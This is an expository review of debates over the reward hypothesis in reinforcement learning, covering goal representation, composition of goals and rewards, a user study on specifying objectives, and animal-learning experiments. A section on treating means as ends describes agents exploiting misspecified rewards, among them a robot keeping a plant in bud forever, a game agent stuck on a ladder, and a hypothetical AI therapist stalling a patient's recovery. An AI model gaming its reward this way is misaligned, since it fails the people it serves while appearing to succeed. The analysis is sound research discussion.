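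Bonet and Geffner used the conversion to test RTDP-Bel, an algorithm designed for goal problems, on discounted problems where the agent sees only part of its environment. On the six largest test problems, RTDP-Bel found the best policy in four and came within the margin of error of the best in the other two. It did less well on the three smallest.

Bonet and Geffner also conclude that goal problems are more expressive than discounted ones. Their goal problems include a cost, which is a negative reward, at every step. Their result therefore compares discounted totals with undiscounted totals that stop at a target. Since both descriptions use numbers at each step, the result doesn't show that target states are more basic than rewards.

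### Whether either description is basic

Every goal that satisfies the axioms can be translated into reward, but this doesn't show that reward is the basic concept. Maximising a bounded, discounted reward can be translated into maximising the chance of reaching a target state, so the same reasoning would make reaching a target state the basic concept. These conclusions contradict each other, so translation can't establish either. Abel and Ho give the linguistic parallel of "Rex chased the neighbor's cat", which has the same meaning in the passive but different grammar. Being able to turn either sentence into the other doesn't show which one a speaker had in mind.

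A translation that works in only one direction shows which description covers more cases, as the robot guard's task does for Markov rewards, but it doesn't show what explains a particular agent's behaviour. One robot might calculate the value of each route from stored rewards, while another searches for any dry route to room 12 and takes the first it finds. In a building with one dry route and one wet one, they would drive the same way every day. An engineer would have to change the building or look at the robots' programs to find out which one uses rewards.

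## How goals are represented and how people state them

A description of a robot's goal has parts, such as "parcel", "in" and "room 12", and an engineer can replace one part and keep the rest. Critics of the reward hypothesis think it matters that a list of rewards has no such parts, even when the rewards rank behaviour correctly.

Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise distilling every goal directly into a reward function. They find the reward hypothesis simple but insufficient for people who specify goals to machines, and for *autotelic* agents, which set their own tasks to explore and learn. Abel and Ho summarise Davidson and Gureckis's argument as saying that different representations of the same goal can make different things easier. One may combine better with other goals, carry over better to new situations, or need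 less experience to learn from.

Autotelic agents, which generate their own goals, need more than a numerical reward. According to the 2020 survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, such an agent has to learn a compact encoding of each goal and a function that measures whether it has achieved the goal. The function can supply reward, but the agent needs the encoding to tell goals apart and to think of new ones.

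### Goals as programs

Gareth Wild set out to park in every space of a supermarket's car park. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) gives this as an example of the unusual goals that people invent and that reinforcement learning rarely models. If the car park has 200 spaces, a reward machine with a separate state for every set of used spaces needs 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰, while a program can track the same goal with a list of which spaces have been used and one rule that applies to every space.

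To collect goals of this kind, Davidson and colleagues put people in a simulated bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a one-player game with a scoring system. They translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Each program has a section on how to play and another on how to score, and can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

In the program for a game of throwing balls into a bin, the first section lists three events in order: the player holds a ball, the ball flies through the air, and it lands in the bin. The second section gives a point for each completed throw. An interpreter turns the program into a reward machine, which computes the score from a record of someone's play.

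The researchers found 126 distinct structures among the parts of the programs, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People seem to build games largely from a small stock of familiar pieces and then add something of their own. They also draw on common sense about physics, as participants threw balls and stacked blocks but never proposed stacking balls.

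Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It scores each candidate on 89 weighted features. It learned the weights by comparing the human games with copies in which parts of the program had been randomly regenerated. An evolutionary search changes and recombines programs, and keeps the highest-scoring game of each type. Of the 2,000 games in the final set, 1,889 scored above the lowest-scoring human game and 1,000 above the median human game.

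These scores come from the model's own measure, so the researchers also asked 100 people to rate games without knowing where they came from. Their 892 evaluations covered seven qualities, including how human-like, creative and fun to play each game was. Generated games of a type that people had also invented did not differ significantly from the human games on any quality. The raters found games of entirely new types less human-like, less fun and harder to understand.

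The first of these results is weaker than it sounds. In the statistical model, the human games scored 1.40 higher on human-likeness than the new types and 0.20 higher than the familiar types. The smaller gap has a standard error of 0.27, so it is compatible with no difference, but also with a difference of 0.7, half the gap for the new types. Agreement among the raters was also fairly low.

Removing the step that recombines parts of different programs made the model clearly worse, which is some evidence that representing goals in parts helps in inventing them. The study is less informative about how people store goals, because the instructions required a scoring system, the researchers translated the descriptions into programs themselves, and they left out six games whose descriptions were unclear or incomplete. The researchers also doubt that a goal such as "I want to do well in school"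 has an obvious program, and suggest that it might correspond to a range of programs.

### Combining goals

Abel and Ho treat reward as the form of a goal and preferences as its meaning. They think a good account of goals has to explain how goals guide rational behaviour and how they combine. For example, someone who wants both to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury still goes on practice runs, but lengthens them gradually.

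The main example is a rat that can have either of two goals. One is to reach a big cheese and a small blue cheese, and the other is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the big cheese is 8 metres straight ahead and the rat's trip ends there. Halfway along, the blue cheese is 3 metres to the left and the pink cheese is 3 metres to the right.

| Route | Length | Cheeses collected |
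|---|---|---|
| Best route for blue and big | 10 m | Blue, big |
| Best route for pink and big | 10 m | Pink, big |
| Average of those two routes | 8 m | Big |
| Best route for all three | 16 m | Blue, pink, big |

Averaging the two routes takes the rat straight down the middle, where it misses both small cheeses. Each route is best for its own goal, but their average is not best for the combined goal. The rat has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. A system that stores only its behaviour, such as the parcel robot with a fixed list of directions, cannot do this.

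Rewards are easier to combine than routes because a designer can add them, but maximising the sum does not always achieve both goals. Suppose the big cheese is worth 20, each small cheese is worth 5, and each metre travelled subtracts 1. When the blue cheese is the only small cheese available, the rat does better to take the detour, which brings 25 − 10 = 15, than to go straight, which brings 20 − 8 = 12. When both small cheeses are available, collecting everything brings only 30 − 16 = 14, so the rat does better to take just one of them. If each small cheese is worth 7 instead, collecting everything brings 18 and taking one brings 17. Either value gives the right behaviour for each goal separately, but of the two, only 7 also gives the right behaviour when the goals are combined.

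Some tasks allow a more reliable method. Abel and Ho cite a Boolean algebra of tasks that Tasse and colleagues developed in 2020. Given a few assumptions, it lets a designer combine ordinary rewards with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a task might end when the rat enters a room, with a reward of 1 if the room suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For "warm and has food", the designer takes the smaller of the two rewards in each room. For "warm or has food", the designer takes the larger, and for "not warm", 1 minus the reward for "warm".

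Values do not combine in the same way. Suppose the rat is one step from a cold larder, one step from a warm but empty attic, and five steps from a warm kitchen with food. With γ at 0.9, the value of looking for food is 1 and so is the value of looking for warmth. The smaller of these is still 1, but the only room with both is the kitchen, which is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66. A rat that has stored a separate value for finishing in each room can avoid the mistake:

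| Room | Food | Warmth | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

It can then head for the kitchen without any further learning.

The algebra counts against the claim that rewards cannot combine logically, but taking the smaller reward works only when a single place can satisfy both goals. No place on the floor has both the blue and the pink cheese, so the rat would also need a record of which cheeses it had eaten.

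### Proposals that start from something other than reward

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that intelligent agents have *goal-models*, which are like models of the world except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, because they score every possible world, usually by simple features such as people's welfare. He considers goal-models local but deep. For example, an architect may know in detail how the parts of her ideal cathedral fit together, yet have no idea how to score a cathedral that falls short, or which of two gambles on flawed cathedrals to take. She keeps making changes that bring the building closer to the ideal.

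Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and it fits some goals better than others. A high-school student who wants to run a large company is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and first has to compare plans by their chances of success. This requires the kind of comparison that expected utility provides, even if success counts as 1 and everything else as 0. The architect is a harder case for the reward hypothesis. If she really has no view about which of two flawed cathedrals is better, her preferences are incomplete, and no reward can rank outcomes exactly as she does. The disagreement is then about what her goal contains as well as how she represents it.

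One reader of Ngo's essay described a program that works somewhat like this, the *decision transformer*, which learns from records of play to predict what players do. To make it play well, its user asks it to predict the next move of a player who will eventually win. According to this reader, it plays decently without a reward function but doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win.

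In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) think that an agent's goal determines which states it distinguishes, whereas reinforcement learning normally starts with a set of states and then attaches rewards to them. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects together as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

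In the telic-state framework, a goal is a preference over *experience distributions*, which specify how likely each sequence of actions and observations is. Equally preferred distributions form one *telic state*. Suppose six routes lead from home to a park and two pass a café. Someone who wants only to reach the park can treat all six as one state. Someone who also wants coffee needs two states, one for the two routes that pass the café and one for the other four.

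A fixed reward function can also rank these routes correctly, but only if the description of each state already includes the café. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a related problem for machines that learn rewards from people. The person may divide the world into states differently from the machine, so the machine has to work out both the rewards and the states they belong to.

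In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) go furthest and propose removing the reward function from planning. They consider the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on problems as large as the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. Their example is a honey badger that must bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain door, and drink often enough to stay alive. A reward for this whole task would be hard to define, and the values computed from it would be of little use once the goal or the world changed.

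They replace the reward with two functions. One, f, gives the probability that an action completes the goal. The other, c, gives the probability that it violates no constraint. The best chance of success from a state x is then:

κ(x) = maxₐ [f c + (1 − f) c E κ(x′)]

The first term covers success on this step, and the second covers carrying on from the next state, x′. The method picks the fastest among plans with the same chance of success. It also records where and when each plan is likely to succeed or fail.

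Suppose the badger can reach some honey in two steps over a ridge, with a 10% chance of a fatal fall, or in six steps through a safe valley. Under the method, the badger takes the valley. With a reward of 1 for the honey and γ at 0.9, it takes the ridge, just as discounting made the parcel robot risk the lift. The valley's value of 0.59 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean certain success after six steps or a 59% chance of success on the next step.

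The record stores probability and time separately, so the badger can chain plans. If the honey takes six steps, the next drink takes five more, and the badger dies after ten steps without water, it can tell that the combined plan fails. The values of the two plans don't contain this information.

The equation for κ nevertheless has the same form as the Bellman equation. Its reward is f c, the probability of succeeding on this step, and its discount factor is (1 − f) c, the probability that the task continues. Both are between 0 and 1 and can change from step to step, as the Markov reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows. So Ringstrom and Schrater have removed the arbitrary numbers a designer would otherwise choose, but the first stage of their method still maximises an expected sum. Their preference for the fastest plan goes beyond maximising an expected sum, because it gives success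 strict priority over speed.

### What a different format changes

A defender of reward can reply that most of these proposals change the format of goals but not their content. Reward-producing programs still output a score, which Davidson and colleagues themselves call reward. Amir and colleagues define goals as preferences over distributions of experiences, and these distributions are much the same as the gambles over histories that Bowling and colleagues use. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation.

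Another reader of Ngo's essay compared the two formats to the names "morning star" and "evening star", which refer to the same planet in different ways. In programming, a function's source code and a table of all its outputs differ in a similar way. If the only question is whether reward can rank behaviour as the goal does, the table is enough, and the objection from structure fails. But the format also affects how a learner gets its reward and reuses what it has learned.

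Suppose the parcel robot serves 50 rooms, and each parcel has a room number on its label. A table of rewards for every combination of label and room has 2,500 entries, which the robot has to learn one by one. The rule "take it to the room on the label" covers them all in one line. But the rule is also a way of computing a reward, because a reward function only has to output a number, and it can be a table, a neural network or a program. So the objection is strong against treating rewards as an unstructured list, but it doesn't count against reward itself.

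Structure can also give a learner more frequent feedback. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes a system that learns what basic symbols mean from a limited set of labelled examples, then combines them into new tasks using reward machines. For each task, the agent trains on frequent rewards that it generates from its understanding of the machine. Because it reuses the symbols, it doesn't need an outside expert to judge every new task. The agent still learns from reward, while the structured description allows the symbols to be recombined.

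The best way to represent a goal for learning may not be the best for planning or conversation. Markov rewards suit the step-by-step calculations of reinforcement learning. Abel and Ho point out that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are similar goals, but the second is a better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. In *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) observe that when a child explains a game she has just invented, other people can immediately play it, judge their progress and suggest variations. A list of the points she awarded on each turn would be much less helpful.

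### How well people specify goals and rewards

Many researchers assume that people find it easier to specify a target state than a reward function. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with 30 people, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. Each task had six or seven statements that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions.

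Half of the participants watched videos of a robot's behaviour and tried to specify an objective that would produce it. In the goal format, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. In the reward format, they filled in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, a participant might give 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers then calculated what a robot would do to maximise the total. Every participant used both formats on all three tasks, which gave 45 attempts per format.

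Only 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 reward functions. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true during the video but not at the end. For example, a participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. No plan can achieve a goal that requires the robot to be holding the suitcase and to have put it down. In the reward format, giving points for holding the suitcase often caused no problem.

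The marking explains part of the gap. A reward function counted as correct even if it also made other behaviour optimal, as a reward of zero for everything would. Four of the 21 correct reward functions did this, but the other 17 are still more than twice as many as the correct goals. Two follow-up studies found a smaller difference. When the videos showed more clearly which facts stopped being true, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. When another 15 people scored facts alone, without actions, they got 10 of 15 right in both formats. The first result therefore seems to be due more to how the study presented the tasks than to a general advantage of rewards.

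The other half of the original participants saw an objective and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 42 times out of 45 with goals and 41 times with rewards.

Even so, people preferred specifying goals. Specifying rewards took about 80% longer, and its average workload rating was 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Of the 15 people who specified objectives, 13 found goals easier. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The samples were small, the tasks involved no chance, and participants could read through every relevant fact. In a real office, nobody could list all the facts and actions in a table.

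Rani and colleagues also give a recipe for turning a correct goal into a reward. When the robot ends the task, it receives the same number of points for each fact in the goal that is true at that moment. They consider it straightforward that this works, but whether it does depends on the discount factor. Suppose a goal consists of two facts worth 1 point each, one is already true, and the other takes ten more steps. With γ at 0.9, stopping now is worth 1 point and finishing the job is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the robot leaves the job half done. As with the rat's cheeses, the goal requires both facts to be true, but the reward adds up points for each one separately.

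### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The participants who gave points for holding the suitcase were rewarding a means to an end. This did little damage because, as Rani and colleagues note, robots in these tasks could not get stuck in loops. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out when loops are possible.

Their example has three states, which one can picture as the stages of a rare plant. On each day that the plant is dormant, it has a 1% chance of forming a bud. A day in bud costs 1 in plant food. The robot gardener can then let the bud open, which gives one day of flowers worth 100 before the plant goes dormant again, or hold the bud back for another day. If the robot always lets the bud open, a full cycle takes 102 days on average, so the owner's average reward is:

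(100 − 1)/102 = 0.97 per day

If the owner, who knows that buds lead to flowers, gives the robot a reward of 2 for each day in bud instead of −1, the robot earns an average of 1 per day, (100 + 2)/102, by letting the bud open and 2 per day by keeping it closed forever. So the robot never lets the plant flower, and the owner loses 1 per day, the worst result possible in this example. Any reward above about 0.99 for a day in bud has the same effect.

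Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing up reward and value. A bud has a low reward but a high value, because flowers usually follow. If the owner's stated reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, a weight of just over 2% on value is enough to keep this plant in bud forever. They prove that the same thing happens with any weight on value, however small, if the final reward is large enough and the wait between opportunities is long enough. The extra rewards of potential-based shaping avoid the problem, because they cancel out over time.

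The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot visit the best state often, and an earlier state is promising, easy to stay in and unrewarding in itself. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires. They offer the example as a mechanism to watch for and leave a more general theorem to later work.

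The mistake can arise without anybody writing a bad reward by hand. Developers often show people pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour, ask which is better, and train a reward function to predict the answers. The standard method assumes that a choice depends only on the rewards inside the two clips. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. If neither clip reaches the treasure, both have a true reward of 0, yet people will tend to prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards it. Suppose they do so 80% of the time. The standard formula then infers that moving closer has an additional reward of:

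ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

When a person chooses between clips by judging what will probably happen next, the method records that judgement as a reward for being in that state. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose between single steps in this way, a method with unlimited data learns each state's value, up to a constant, instead of its reward. Van Roy describes a remedy he developed with Marklund, which adds the expected future value to each clip's score so that the learner can estimate reward and value separately.

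Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later for longer periods. An AI therapist that is rewarded for each short success, but gets no reward after the patient recovers, may keep the patient at one minute indefinitely.

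A reward function can express each of these goals correctly by rewarding only the flowers, the key or the recovery. But a reward value doesn't show whether the designer valued something for itself or for what it leads to. A program with separate sections for playing and scoring can record that distinction, but only if its writer puts each item in the right section, and many of Rani and colleagues' participants listed intermediate steps as part of the goal. In their goal format, this mistake made the goal impossible, so a planner would have found no plan and the user would have noticed. By contrast, a robot that maximises reward always has something to do, even when its reward contains this mistake, and its owner may wait a long time for flowers before suspecting the reward.

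## Evidence from animals and people

To find out whether a rat uses stored rewards, psychologists change what an outcome is worth to it and then watch what it does before it has had a chance to learn from the change. They need this indirect test because they can't read a rat's program as an engineer can read a robot's.

### Spoiling the food

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then let one group eat the pellets and made them ill afterwards with an injection of lithium chloride. A second group had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. In the final test, the rats had the lever again but it delivered nothing, so they could not learn anything new about the pellets by pressing it. The first group pressed less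 than the second.

A simple temporal-difference learner would not have behaved this way. Suppose it has stored a value of 5 for pressing the lever and 1 for grooming. The illness makes the pellets unappealing, but the learner hasn't pressed the lever since, so the stored value is still 5. It would at first press as often as a rat from the second group, and unrewarded presses would then lower the stored value equally in both groups. A planner that stores "pressing brings pellets" separately from how good pellets are would immediately press less.

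Psychologists call this test *outcome devaluation*. They call an action that passes it *goal-directed* and one that fails it a *habit*. The same animal can have both. Adams later found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted to eat.

The knowledge behind goal-directed actions can be specific. In another set of experiments, thirsty rats learned several actions that produced drinks with slightly different flavours. After one flavour became associated with illness, the rats performed the actions that had produced it less often than the other actions. They performed them more often if the flavour had instead become associated with sugar.

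These results rule out the theory that all of a rat's actions come from values attached to the actions themselves. They don't show that rats have goals instead of rewards, although the term "goal-directed" can be misread that way. A planner can store a pellet's quality as a reward, and illness can change that reward.

### Learning a maze without food

Adams and Dickinson's result belongs to an older dispute. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), stimulus-response theories dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. These theories held that experience strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought instead that a rat in a maze learns something more like a map.

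Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 in a maze with 14 choice points, which each rat ran once a day. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found food only from day 11. On day 12, this group made far fewer errors, and it soon did at least as well as the rats that had always found food. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had been learning the maze without showing it, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

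The speed of the change is hard to explain with simple temporal-difference learning, which extends the effect of the food back by only one choice point per trip. The first time a rat finds food, only the value of the last choice point rises. The value of the first choice point doesn't change until the fourteenth trip, which takes two weeks at one trip a day. Faster versions credit every step of a trip at once, but they also give some credit to wrong turns.

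The first ten days may not have been free of reward. Rats without food also made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed, perhaps because they liked being out of the maze and the exit was at the end. A small reward like this could explain the slow improvement, but not why the third group improved so much overnight, unless the rats already knew more about the maze than their behaviour had shown.

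Reinforcement learning can also account for this with a *successor representation*, M(s, s′), which stores how often the animal expects to visit place s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a place is then:

v(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

If M from the entrance to the food box is 0.3 and food worth 10 appears in the box, the value of the entrance rises from 0 to 3 as soon as the rat learns about the food. Because M records where the animal usually went, what the animal learns depends on how it explored. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses this to explain why some kinds of early experience help more than others. It discusses an experiment by Karn and Munn with five groups of rats. Some only got used to confinement, while others explored the maze for five days, on trips that ended where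 the food would later be. The type of experience significantly affected later learning.

Latent learning therefore rules out the theory that rats learn only by strengthening rewarded responses. It doesn't settle whether rats have rewards, because a mental map of a maze doesn't determine where the rat will go. Tolman and Honzik's rats made full use of their maps only when there was something they wanted at the end of the maze.

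### Wanting salt for the first time

The rats in the devaluation experiment had a bad experience with the pellets, but Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, looked for a change in what rats want that no experience could explain. They used 12 rats and three levers that slid out of the wall. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third before nothing. The rats didn't have to do anything to get the liquids. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

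The researchers then gave the rats injections that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, although salt had never tasted good to them.

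The rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing and treated the sugar lever as before, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable. Later that day, they tasted the salty water again, and their facial reactions were now mostly positive, but this did not make the salt lever more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever had lost much of its attraction.

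This result rules out a fixed value learned from past reward. If a rat has stored a value of −4 for the lever and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result, one appearance without salt raises it only to −3.6, and no average of unpleasant experiences can be positive. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments that agree with this result. Rats short of sodium drank plain sour or bitter liquids that they had once tasted mixed with salt, again before they had tasted salt while short of sodium.

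Robinson and Berridge explain the change with Zhang and colleagues' model, in which the present state of the brain adjusts a learned value. Leaving out later rewards, the formula is:

present value = learned value + log κ

When the rat is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value stays the same. If the learned value is −2 and the shortage raises κ to 20, the present value is about −2 + 3 = 1. The model adds log κ because multiplying a negative value by a positive number could never make it positive.

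The formula doesn't explain why the rats ignored the control lever. That lever's learned value was about 0, so the same adjustment would raise it to 3 and make it more attractive than the salt lever. The adjustment must therefore apply only to cues for salt, which requires a rat to remember which taste each lever predicts. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and think the rats used a memory of the sensation of saltiness, separate from any memory of how good or bad it had been.

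Other experiments have found much slower changes. Robinson and Berridge note that rats newly short of sodium have failed to perform actions that had earlier produced salt until they tasted salt in that state. The same can happen with hunger. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, then tested them hungry without delivering any food. They pressed no more than before unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue can become attractive at once, whereas an action often depends on a memory of how good its outcome was.

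*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes an experiment by Mollenauer that doesn't fit this division neatly. Rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry ran more slowly as soon as they stopped being hungry, before they could learn that the food was worth less. Perhaps hunger makes rats run faster in general, whatever they expect to find. If the division is nevertheless roughly right, rats do not store a single reward value for salt that guides everything they do, because they can approach a cue for salt before they will work for salt.

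### Reward that depends on the body

A defender of reward can reply that salt never had a fixed reward to begin with. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed this idea into *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, where homeostasis means keeping the body's internal conditions near their best levels, or *set points*. The *drive*, D, measures the distance between the body's present condition and its set points. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

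r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a rat's sodium set point is 0 and a squirt of salty water adds 4 units. If the rat is at 0, the squirt moves it 4 units away from the set point, so its reward is −4. If the rat is at −6, the squirt reduces its distance from the set point from 6 units to 2, so its reward is 4.

A rat that had stored only a value of −4 for the lever would still avoid it after the injections. To stop avoiding it, the rat must also remember that the lever predicts salt and work out what salt would do for its body now. The experiment is therefore evidence against rats relying on stored values alone, but it is compatible with a planner whose reward depends on bodily state.

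This definition of reward also ties it closely to a target state. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted rewards add up to:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

An animal can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by staying as close to the set points as possible, especially in the near future. It gains nothing by starving itself to enjoy a meal. For example, with γ at 0.9, going from a distance of 0 to 5 and back gives a return of −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5.

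A small change to the formula, making each reward D(before) − γD(after), would undo this. The reward would then be pure potential-based shaping, with −D as the potential, and would give the animal no reason to eat as long as the drive stayed within limits.

Researchers have since applied the theory to salt. The model in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) combines a drive with the taste of sodium. Taste matters because an animal has to respond when it tastes salt, before the sodium reaches its blood. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) uses a utility function that depends on the animal's state, so salt is attractive during a shortage and unpleasant otherwise.

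Brain measurements support part of this account. Many researchers think midbrain dopamine neurons carry a learning signal about reward. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the activity of these neurons when animals tasted salt depended on the animals' sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region these neurons supply, did not reduce the appetite for salt, though it did affect how much water the animals drank. Robinson and Berridge had found their largest increase in activity in the same region, in a separate group of rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium. The region may respond to salt cues without being necessary for wanting salt.

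Homeostasis explains hunger and thirst better than it explains curiosity. Barto cites experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950, Harlow and colleagues found that rhesus monkeys learned to open a complicated mechanical puzzle over many hours, even though they got no food or water for succeeding.

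One could add exploration to the list of drives, but the psychologist Robert White objected in 1959 that no bodily deficit causes it. An exploring animal also often seeks more novelty, whereas a hungry one tries to reduce its hunger. Barto responds by dropping the set point and keeping the reward, since reinforcement learning works with any reward signal and novelty can therefore be rewarding directly.

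### Goals that change what counts as reward

Just as thirst can change how rewarding a drink is, a goal might change how rewarding other outcomes are. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that goals have this effect in people. It defines a goal as a representation of a future state that someone is motivated to bring about.

Runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the times they aimed for. Two friends who both finish in 3 hours 55 minutes may feel differently if one wanted to beat four hours and the other 3 hours 50. Similarly, people choose faster among valuable items than among less valuable ones when the task is to pick the best, but more slowly when the task is to pick the worst. Their speed seems to depend on how well an item fits the task, not just on how much they like it, although Molinaro and Collins think attention is probably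 involved too.

Satisfaction and speed are only indirect evidence about reward, because neither shows that people learned from the outcome. More direct evidence is that people can learn from outcomes that are new to them and have no value of their own, if the outcomes fit their current goal. For example, a player who hears that a green triangle means success in this round can immediately start learning from the triangles which moves work, even though no earlier pairing with food or money has made them rewarding.

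People can also stick to a goal when switching would earn them more under a simple reward. In one experiment, people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. Once they had chosen one, an apparently random disruption left them nearer to the other, but they usually carried on towards the first. Someone maximising a reward for reaching either target, minus a penalty for each step, would have switched.

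A reward function can still represent these findings. A designer can add the current goal to the state, as one would add thirst, and make the reward for a triangle or a finishing time depend on it. The function then assigns the right rewards, but something else has to determine the goal. Views differ on whether reward comes first, so that a goal is whatever an agent expects to bring reward, or the goal comes first and determines which outcomes count as rewards.

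Molinaro and Collins defend parts of both views. They treat choosing a goal as a decision like any other, based on how valuable the possible goals seem. Someone may decide to become a doctor because of the salary and the comforts it buys, or because other people want to. People also tend to return to tasks they have succeeded at. But the theory is circular if goals determine what is valuable and value determines which goals people choose. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge this, and suggest that the circularity might help explain habits and addiction.

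However, the satisfaction of reaching a goal can't fully explain why people choose it. A runner who cared only about the satisfaction of beating her target would choose an easy one, such as finishing within ten hours. Most runners choose a harder target, so something else must influence their choice, such as their health, a rival's time or what they think they can do.

In Taha's account of the discussion between Sutton and Haas, motivations are involuntary, and a person who enjoys pizza can't decide to dislike it. This favours treating reward as more basic than goals. But the discussion also allowed for a "rational intelligence" that sets goals which don't bring the most immediate reward. So people may be able to choose what they count as success even if they can't choose what they enjoy.

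### Where reward comes from

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has argued that reinforcement learning is wrong to place reward in the agent's environment. The salt experiment partly supports his criticism, because the lever and the salty water were the same on both days and only the rat had changed.

Barto's answer is to redraw the boundary between agent and environment. An animal's environment then includes all of its body and brain except the part that learns from reward, just as the parcel robot's environment includes its wheels and battery. All reward signals therefore come from inside the organism. The brain produces one in response to an external event such as a pat on the head, or to a drink combined with thirst. It can also produce one from a memory, without any outside event.

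This answers Goldberg's objection for animals, because the mathematics is the same wherever the boundary lies, but it also makes the theory less informative. Barto acknowledges that reinforcement learning doesn't explain how the reward signal arises. He considers this an advantage, because researchers can combine the same learning methods with many accounts of motivation.

Barto's own account for animals is evolutionary. He describes simulations in which Satinder Singh and colleagues searched for the reward functions that produced the fittest agents. They let agents learn from each candidate function in many environments, then judged the function by the agents' evolutionary fitness, which they measured separately from reward. Functions that also rewarded behaviour useful in almost every environment could produce fitter agents than functions that rewarded only behaviour directly tied to survival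 and reproduction. Barto thinks this is why animals find exploration and play rewarding.

Barto compares this to learning within a lifetime. A place becomes valuable to an animal if it predicts food. Similarly, over many generations, an activity becomes rewarding in itself if it predicts reproductive success. Evolution can use only regularities that last. If berries are always red but grow in a different valley each generation, animals may evolve to find red berries attractive, but each animal has to learn the way to the valley.

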